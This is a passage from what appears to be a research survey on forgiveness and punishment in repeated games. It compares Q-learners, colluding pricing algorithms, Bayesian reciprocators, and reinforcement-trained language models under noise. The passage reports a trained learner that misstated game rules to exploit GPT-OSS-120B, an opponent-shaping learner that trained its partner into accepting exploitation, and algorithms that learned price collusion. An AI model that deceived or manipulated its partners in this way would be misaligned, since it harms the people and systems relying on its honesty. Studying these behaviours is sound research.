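In ordinary Pong, judging by results worked as well as judging by actions and took much less computation. In risky Pong, judging by results failed, and partners did better by defecting. After a defector had scored five times, there was still a 59% chance that the agent had lost nothing, so the agent often got evidence of defection late. The games lasted 1,000 time steps, too few for the long-run guarantees to help.

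In risky Pong, two copies of the agent that judged partners by their actions averaged −3.6 points, compared with −0.2 for two copies of the outcome-based agent. This may be because the random penalties made the action-based agent's simulated estimates less reliable, causing it to punish partners that had done nothing wrong.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also describe a case where results are misleading. One player divides money by choosing between two dice, one that usually gives an equal split and one that usually doesn't. If the first die gives an unequal split, a partner who judges by results will treat the player as a defector, while one who judges by actions will not. People in experiments with this game also respond strongly to the result. Neither method is enough for every game, since an agent cannot judge by actions in Fishery, where it never sees what its partner does.

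Both agents learned their cooperative and selfish policies in training, but the researchers wrote the rule for switching between them and chose how much bad behavior it would forgive. Ordinary selfish training produced defectors in all of these games. Forgiveness still affected what a partner learned. A new selfish learner learned to cooperate when Lerer and Peysakhovich trained it in Coins against their tit-for-tat agent, whereas learners trained against pure cooperators or pure defectors learned to take every coin.

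### Learned punishments in a noisy market

Research on price-fixing provides better evidence that learners can acquire temporary punishment on their own. In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021) had Q-learners control the output of two simulated firms. Producing more is equivalent to defecting, because it raises a firm's own profit but lowers the price for both. Joint profit is highest when each firm produces 75 units, which earns them an average of 11,250 each. In the competitive equilibrium, each produces 100 units and earns 10,000.

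The market price was a demand level minus the firms' combined output. Demand was 290 or 310 in each period, with equal probability. The learners could see only the previous price, so they could not always tell weak demand from a rival's extra output. A price of 140 could mean that both firms had produced 75 units when demand was low, or that one had produced 75 and the other 95 when demand was high. Both learners saw the same price, so the signal was public.

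The researchers ran 1,000 sessions. Exploration declined over time, and each session continued until neither learner's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. The firms ended up with 76% of the possible gain from collusion, or about 10,950 each.

On average, the learners raised output after a low price, but by less in each successive period. To see why this punishment ends, suppose each firm produces one extra unit for every 4 points by which the last price fell short of normal. If weak demand lowers the price by 20, each firm adds 5 units, and the next price is 10 below normal even if demand has recovered. The firms then add 2.5 units each, the shortfall drops to 5, and it keeps halving. A learner that remembers only the last price cannot count the periods of a punishment, but it can tell from that price how much punishment remains.

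The learners responded similarly when the researchers forced one firm to raise its output. The other firm raised its own, and both gradually returned to their earlier levels. Punishing a low price is wasteful when weak demand caused it, but a firm that excused every low price would let its rival cheat and blame demand. An accidental defection creates the same difficulty in the prisoner's dilemma. The learners punished low prices briefly rather than ignoring them.

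Calzolari and colleagues compared four versions of the market to find out how much the uncertainty reduced the firms' gains from collusion. The table gives the share of the possible gain that the firms achieved in each version.

| What each firm could see | Constant demand | Varying demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms' past output | 84.2% | 79.7% |
| Past price only | 89.6% | 76.3% |

Varying demand lowered the gain by 4.4 points when firms could see each other's output and by 13.4 when they could see only the price. The researchers use the difference, about 9 points, as their estimate of the harm from imperfect information. With demand ranging from 250 to 350, the same calculation gives nearly 18 points, although they report about 17. Collusion therefore survived fairly large shocks. Letting the learners remember three past prices instead of one lowered the gain to 64.5%, probably because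 the larger table took longer to learn.

### Whether the punishments are real

Economists disagree about whether such patterns deter cheating or are artefacts of learning. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that they call collusion genuine if rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, and spurious if the algorithms have failed to learn that undercutting would be profitable. Some researchers, including Abada and Lambin, attribute the high prices to imperfect exploration. The noisy-market researchers defended their interpretation in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021), arguing that algorithms which explore at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies.

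In the most thorough test so far, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners to set prices in a market without noise, where each could see the other's last price. They then switched learning off and forced one firm in each pair to cut its price for one period. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and prices later returned to their earlier pattern in 98% of pairs.

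But when the researchers forced a firm to *raise* its price, a cooperative move, the rival also cut its price in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from every possible starting point, so a return to high prices does not show that the learners had responded to cheating.

The punishments also failed to make all cheating unprofitable. A one-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best possible deviation raised a firm's profit by 17.5% on average. In all but one pair, at least one firm could have gained by changing its strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the high prices lasted because the learners never tried the profitable deviations. When they matched firms from different training runs, collusion fell by 80%, so the learned strategies sustained collusion mainly between firms that had trained together.

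These results weaken the case for learned punishment in the noisy market but don't settle the question. The average strategy in the noisy market was to reduce output when the price rose, which is the cooperative response, whereas firms in the noiseless market responded to price rises by cutting prices. Varying demand also kept moving the price after exploration had faded, so the learners kept practising their responses to small changes. But strategies varied a lot between sessions, and an average can suggest a rule that few pairs followed. Calculating each firm's best deviation in the noisy market would show whether its punishments deter cheating.

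Learners can acquire a temporary punishment even if their exploration never fades, at least when they can see each other's moves, although some critics also blame the punishments on fading exploration. In the simulations by Meylahn and Schäfer, where exploration never faded, win-stay, lose-shift, which punishes for one round, could still be among the dominant strategies.

### Inferring a strategy from a few moves

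A player can also see every move correctly and still misjudge its partner, because different strategies can produce the same moves. Kim and colleagues study a newcomer who watches a population play before choosing its own strategy. Everyone in the population uses the same deterministic memory-one rule, and trembles are rare. The newcomer sees enough moves to know what usually happens, but too few to learn how players respond to errors.

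If nearly every move is a defection, three rules fit the moves equally well: always defect, one-step grim trigger, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which cooperates only when the players' last moves differed. The newcomer considers them equally likely and chooses the rule with the highest expected payoff. As before, a player who cooperates loses c points and gives the partner 1.

Win-stay, lose-shift loses c/2 points a round against a player who always defects, because it cooperates every other round. Against one-step grim trigger it earns (1 − 3c)/5, since occasional errors let the two cooperate for a while. But it earns almost 1 point a round against (0, 1, 1, 0), which it can exploit in almost every round. One-step grim trigger, the main alternative, earns about 2/3 of a point a round against (0, 1, 1, 0) and nothing against the other two. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore has the higher expected payoff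 when c is below 16/33.

With c at 0.2, the newcomer expects win-stay, lose-shift to earn about 0.33 points a round. If the population in fact always defects, the newcomer will lose 0.1 points a round. But if all players reason this way, they switch to win-stay, lose-shift, and cooperation becomes the norm.

The next newcomers see almost only cooperation, so they cannot tell whether the population always cooperates, follows (1, 1, 1, 0), or uses win-stay, lose-shift. Win-stay, lose-shift is still the best choice as long as the cost c is below 2/9. At higher costs, (0, 0, 0, 1) looks better and cooperation is no longer secure.

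Below 2/9, uncertainty about strategies can therefore move a population from universal defection to stable cooperation. A newcomer who knew that everyone always defected would always defect too, whatever the cost of cooperating. The result requires newcomers to give all three explanations similar weight and calculate a best reply, which an ordinary Q-learner doesn't do. It also applies to newcomers who have too little evidence about strategies, and doesn't cover misread moves.

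### Inferring intentions with Bayes' rule

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed a player that infers its partner's intentions and decides how much to care about the partner's payoff. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator. It chooses the move with the highest value of

own payoff + partner's payoff × probability that the partner is also a Bayesian Reciprocator.

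The agent starts by assigning a 50% probability to one partner type and divides the rest among the other types it considers, such as selfish players and unconditional altruists. After each move, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, allowing for the chance that the partner meant to do something else. It also considers what the partner believed, so it can distinguish a selfish refusal from a justified response to an earlier defection.

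Suppose Alice and Bob can each give up 1 point so that the other gets 3, and 10% of moves go wrong. Bob is a Bayesian Reciprocator, and he gives whenever he thinks the probability that Alice is also one is above one third. If Alice gives nothing at her first opportunity, that probability falls from 50% to 17%, and Bob stops giving. If she gives once and then fails to, the probability is still 50%, so he excuses the failure. Bob therefore becomes more forgiving as he becomes surer of Alice, whereas generous tit-for-tat forgives with a fixed probability.

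The researchers tested this player in simulated evolution. When pairs played nine varied games, it outcompeted selfish players as long as fewer than 30% of moves were accidental. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and similar rules broke down at error rates above about 10%, while this player sustained cooperation at two to three times that rate.

Cooperation was much less robust to misperceived moves than to accidental ones in a test where players met only once but could observe everyone else's games. It survived accidental moves at rates above 20%, but selfish players took over once the rate of perception errors reached 7.5%. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did not report the same comparison for two players in a repeated game, where the limits could be different.

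Perception errors do more damage because each player assumes that the others saw the same events. If Bob misreads Alice's gift as a refusal, he concludes that she is probably selfish and expects everyone else to think so too. When he then refuses to help her, the others see him mistreat a generous player and think less of him. Reasoning about her intentions doesn't protect him, because he starts from a refusal that never happened.

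A Q-learner has to experience many defections before it can estimate whether forgiving them increases its reward. The Bayesian Reciprocator, by contrast, can excuse the first accident it encounters because its designers gave it a list of possible partners, an error rate and a reason to value a fellow cooperator's payoff. Experience changes its beliefs about a partner, but not the rule it uses to decide whether to forgive based on those beliefs.

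Inference would be much harder if the model allowed for private misreadings, because Bob would have to consider what Alice thinks he saw, what she thinks he believes she saw, and so on. The designers assumed shared observations partly to avoid this chain of beliefs, which quickly requires too much computation.

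## Reinforcement-trained language models and the terms of a fair comparison

Researchers can also train a language model on the game itself. The model starts out behaving like a prompted model, then changes in response to the points it earns, as a Q-learner does. It could in principle read a warning about noise and also learn whether forgiving earns more points. So far, the main studies of this kind have tested whether partners can exploit the trained models, not how the models respond to flipped or misread moves.

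### What ordinary training does to cooperation

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with the conventional payoffs. They called the moves A and B and never named the game, so that the models could not just repeat what they had read about it. Each model played against itself. The training method, a multi-agent version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes a move more likely if the points that follow it are above the average for comparable games.

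Every model's score began above the mutual-defection payoff, then drifted down towards it. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, got the same result with a small Gemma model, a different training method and 20-round games. Their two learners ended with exactly 1 point each per round.

Ordinary training treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment and ignores how the partner will change in response to the learner's updates. When both players mostly cooperate, each learns that defecting earns more. Both end up defecting, so there is no cooperation left for an accidental defection to disrupt.

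### How Advantage Alignment changes the learning signal

To prevent this collapse, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, a method first developed for small neural networks. The method assumes that an agent's partner tends to choose moves that are valuable to the partner. The agent can therefore encourage its partner to treat it well by making later rounds go well for the partner after good treatment and badly after bad treatment.

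A player's advantage in a round is how much more it earns from that round onwards than the average in comparable games. Call the agent's advantage in round t Aₜ and its partner's Bₜ. Ordinary training credits the agent's move with Aₜ alone. Advantage Alignment credits it with

Aₜ + βγBₜ × (γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …),

where β sets the strength of the added term and γ is the discount factor. The sum in brackets is positive if the agent has recently been doing well and negative if it has been doing badly.

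In the prisoner's dilemma, Piche and colleagues set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.9. Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −0.3 for the agent and +1 for its partner. Ordinary training would make cooperation less likely. If the agent's advantage was +1 in the previous round and zero before that, the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.405. The total is then +0.105, and cooperation becomes more likely. If the previous round's advantage was −1 instead, the total is −0.705, and training makes cooperation even less likely than ordinary training would.

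The added term does not distinguish accidents from deliberate defections, so a flipped move that lost the agent points would lower its advantage just as a deliberate defection would. A record of cooperation would do little to offset this, because advantages are relative to other games. Once most games are cooperative, a cooperative round is about average and adds almost nothing to the sum. The added term would therefore tend to favor retaliation after an accident. The ordinary term would still include the points lost in any feud that followed, and finding out which effect is stronger would require training with noise.

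### How the trained agents scored

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B eight times with this method. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents earned close to the full 3 points a round with each other and with a program that always cooperated. Against a constant defector, they lost only the opening round, so they earned 9 points over a ten-round game, 1 fewer than a second defector would have earned. When the researchers removed the added term, every run they tried ended in mutual defection.

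An untrained model that the researchers told to play tit-for-tat also behaved much like tit-for-tat in this game. Training made more difference in two richer games. In Split No-Comm, players divide hats, books and balls, which they may value differently. In Trust-and-Split, they exchange messages about how much they value some coins, then each proposes how many to take. The prompted model did not achieve robust cooperation in either game.

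The next table gives average points per round in these games, with the first-named player's score first. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperators and defectors were trained models, because fixed programs could not take part in the conversation.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
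| Advantage Alignment and defector | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

The trained agents lost very little to defectors, while unconditional cooperators lost a lot. The trained agents also took some advantage of the unconditional cooperators, so they were not simply generous. In each of these games, two of the eight training runs ended in near-constant defection, and the averages include these failures.

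Piche and colleagues also trained new selfish learners against fixed opponents in Trust-and-Split. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, a learner began to profit after about 50 training steps. The learner sometimes misstated the rules of rock-paper-scissors, which determined who valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B went along with the misstatements. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, the learner could not profit in this way and learned to cooperate. Lerer and Peysakhovich had found the same when they trained a selfish learner against their tit-for-tat agent in Coins.

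### Robustness to exploitation is not robustness to noise

Piche and colleagues report no flipped or misread moves in training or testing, and describe their prisoner's dilemma as deterministic. The other two games have random item values or hands, but each player's proposal takes effect as made and both players see it. The experiments show that the agents resist exploitation, but not how they handle errors.

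The agents met some unexpected defections in training because the researchers sampled their moves at a temperature of 1. The researchers did not control or report how often this happened.

The prisoner's dilemma scores cannot fill this gap, because tit-for-tat and grim trigger would earn the same scores. Without errors, both rules earn 3 points a round with a copy of themselves, an unconditional cooperator or a tit-for-tat player, and both average 0.9 points a round over ten rounds against a constant defector. With 10% trembles, however, two tit-for-tat players would average 2.56 points a round each over ten rounds and two grim trigger players 2.13, compared with 2.89 for two players who always cooperate.

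Example transcripts provide some evidence that the trained agents are not grim. In one prisoner's dilemma, the agent defected in round 3 after its partner defected, then cooperated in rounds 4 and 5 once the partner cooperated again. Mutual cooperation resumed because the partner accepted the punishment, whereas a tit-for-tat partner would have retaliated. In a Split No-Comm transcript, the agent punished for two rounds before cooperating again. A few transcripts cannot establish how often the agents return to cooperation, or whether two of them could do so together.

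### Other ways of training language models on these games

Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of their two learners a way to influence the other's training. This "shaper" played five 20-round games before each update, while its partner updated after every game. The shaper could therefore learn how its own moves changed the partner's later behavior. It ended up earning 3.96 points a round, and its partner 0.10.

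With scores like these, the partner must have cooperated in nearly every round while the shaper defected. This partner would score as extremely forgiving on a test that counted only how often an agent cooperates after being exploited, but it had learned to accept exploitation. When the researchers gave the shaper its highest payoff for mutual cooperation, it led its partner to cooperate too, and the partner earned 2.86. Garcia Segura and colleagues report no trials with flipped moves in either case.

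Training against varied partners may have a similar effect without a designated shaper. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) trained sequence models, the broad class that includes language models, against diverse players. The models learned to adapt to each partner during a game, which also made them vulnerable to extortion. Weis and colleagues argue that the resulting pressure on both sides leads to cooperation. The result concerns diverse partners rather than errors, but a model that infers its partner's strategy from the history seems well placed to recognize an isolated accident.

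Another approach adds a moral penalty to the game's payoffs. An undated model card on the website of FriendliAI, a model-hosting company, describes a training method that deducts points when the model defects against a partner that cooperated on its last move. Each training episode was a single move against a tit-for-tat partner, with an invented history.

The penalty applies only after the partner has cooperated. After the partner defects, the model can defect without penalty, and defecting always earns more in a single move. If the penalty is large enough to outweigh that gain, the best rule for this reward is therefore (1, 0, 1, 0), or tit-for-tat. Gemma-2-2B learned exactly this rule. Mistral 7B instead cooperated almost unconditionally, at (0.94, 1, 1, 1), although the reward did not favor cooperating after a defection. Its original behavior may have survived the training, which lasted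 only 70 steps and used invented histories in which 75% of the partner's moves were cooperative.

Neither model could have learned that forgiveness restores cooperation, because no episode continued long enough for that to happen. Their rules would still respond very differently to an accidental defection. Two players using Mistral's rule would normally recover in one round and average about 2.85 points each at 10% noise, while two using Gemma's would average 2.25, like any tit-for-tat pair. But a persistent defector would earn 4.39 against Mistral's rule and only 1.60 against Gemma's.

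*Pedagogical Games* (2026) examined whether moral rewards affect behavior outside the game. Training reduced harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments by up to 35%, but only when the model had trained on repeated public goods games. Training on two-player games of reciprocity did not transfer. The study measured harmful actions rather than recovery after a defection, so it does not show whether such a model forgives more. Its results are a reason not to assume that reciprocity learned in a two-player game will carry over to other settings.

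### Why the results cannot be set side by side

The next two tables compare the conditions in these studies with those in some of the earlier ones. The first covers noise and information.

| Study | Player | Noise | Knowledge of noise | Visible history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | Prompted GPT-4 | None, but the partner defects once | Warned of mistakes in one version | Whole game |
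| Pal and colleagues | Five prompted models | None | None to know of | One or two described rounds |
| Tirapongprasert and colleagues | Prompted Gemma | 10% trembles | Warned, but not told the rate | Whole game, as executed |
| *The Memory Curse* | Seven prompted models | None injected | None to know of | 0 to 80 rounds |
| Willis and colleagues | Programs written by models | 10% trembles | Unclear | Varies by program |
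| Piche and colleagues | Trained Qwen | None reported | None to know of | Whole game |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | Trained Gemma | None reported | None to know of | Last round, plus running counts for the shaper |
| FriendliAI model card | Trained Gemma and Mistral | None reported | None to know of | Invented history |
| Usui and Ueda | Q-learner | 0% or 1% trembles by the partner | Only through its effect on points | Last round |
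| Meylahn and Schäfer | Q-learners | Exploration equal to 5–10% trembles | Only through its effect on points | Last round |

The second covers the games and how each study measured the outcome. Payoffs are in the order T, R, P, S, and those for Garcia Segura and colleagues are inferred from their scores.

| Study | Payoffs | Horizon | Partner | Outcome measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | 10, 8, 5, 0 | 10 rounds, known | Fixed program | Moves after the defection |
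| Pal and colleagues | 5, 3, 1, 0 | One answer at a time | None | Cooperation after each outcome |
| Tirapongprasert and colleagues | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 30 rounds, length hidden | Another Gemma agent | Return to cooperation after mutual defection |
| *The Memory Curse* | Varied by game | Up to 500 rounds, 99% chance of another | Copies of itself | Cooperation rate |
| Willis and colleagues | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1,000 rounds | Programs by the same model | Payoffs and takeovers |
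| Piche and colleagues | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 10 rounds | Itself, fixed programs, new learners | Average reward |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 20 rounds | Another learner | Average reward |
| FriendliAI model card | Random, from 1 to 10 | One move | Tit-for-tat | Cooperation after each outcome |
| Usui and Ueda | 6, 4, 1, 0 | Continuing play | Fixed rule | Rule learned |
| Meylahn and Schäfer | Many sets | 200 million rounds | Another learner | How often cooperative rules dominate |

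None of these studies tests a reinforcement-trained language model with injected noise. Any contrast between GPT-4's reputation for being unforgiving and the success of Advantage Alignment would therefore mostly reflect differences between the tests. GPT-4 would look as robust as the trained Qwen agents against constant cooperators and constant defectors. It seemed unforgiving only against a partner that defected once, and Piche and colleagues report no scores against such a partner.

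The length of the game can also change the result of the comparison. In a table of payoffs that Tirapongprasert and colleagues appear to have calculated from the games with messages, two neutral Gemma agents averaged 2.33 points a round over 30 rounds. At the same noise rate, two tit-for-tat players who open with cooperation would average 2.37 over 30 rounds but 2.25 in the long run. Gemma's average is therefore lower than tit-for-tat's over the same number of rounds, though higher than tit-for-tat's long-run average.

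Self-play scores further complicate the comparison because they reflect both players' behavior. Affonso therefore included games against thirteen standard strategies, so that every model faced the same partner rules. One of these strategies, suspicious tit-for-tat, defects in the first round and then copies the model's last move. If the model opens with cooperation, this partner behaves exactly like a tit-for-tat player that defected by accident in the first round. The model's next few moves would show whether it keeps cooperating or retaliates and sets off further defections.

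Self-play is especially likely to inflate trained agents' scores, because the agents may have learned conventions that work only with each other. Piche and colleagues always matched agents from the same training run. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's study, collusion between pricing algorithms fell by 80% when they were paired with algorithms from other runs, so the Qwen agents' scores could also fall with unfamiliar partners.

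A fairer experiment would compare three versions of one language model: one prompted to reciprocate, one trained without noise and one trained with it. Each would face the same fixed partners, with and without trembles, and the experimenter would log both intended and executed moves. All three would need the same warning about errors, or none, because otherwise the warning could cause a difference between the prompted and trained versions. Piche and colleagues already have most of what this requires, including the same game for a prompted model and a trained one.

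### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

Even a well-matched experiment would need a definition of success. The next table compares win-stay, lose-shift, which patient Q-learners can learn, with generous tit-for-tat, the known rule closest to Llama 3.3's prompted answers in Pal and colleagues' test. It uses the conventional payoffs and gives generous tit-for-tat a one-third chance of forgiving a defection. The two payoff measures assume 10% trembles. Defecting against a constant defector would earn 1.29 points per round, and loss to a defector is how much less the rule earns against the same opponent.

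| Measure | Win-stay, lose-shift | Generous tit-for-tat | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery time after one tremble | 2 rounds | 3 rounds on average | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| Payoff in self-play | 2.60 | 2.74 | Generous tit-for-tat |
| Loss to a constant defector | 0.44 | 0.35 | Generous tit-for-tat |
| Cooperation after being exploited | 0% | 33% | Generous tit-for-tat |
| Cooperation after mutual defection | 100% | 33% | Win-stay, lose-shift |

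Win-stay, lose-shift recovers faster but earns less because it passes through mutual defection, which lowers the pair's combined payoff more than a longer dispute in which only one player defects at a time. Recovery time measures only the length of a dispute, not the payoff lost during it.

Win-stay, lose-shift loses more to a constant defector than generous tit-for-tat does because it cooperates more often. Without noise, it would cooperate in half of all rounds, while generous tit-for-tat would cooperate in a third.

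Language-model studies tend to use the last two measures in the table, which rank the rules in opposite orders. Win-stay, lose-shift would look completely unforgiving on Pal and colleagues' question about a lone defection, but perfectly forgiving on the measure that Tirapongprasert and colleagues used for Gemma, the chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection.
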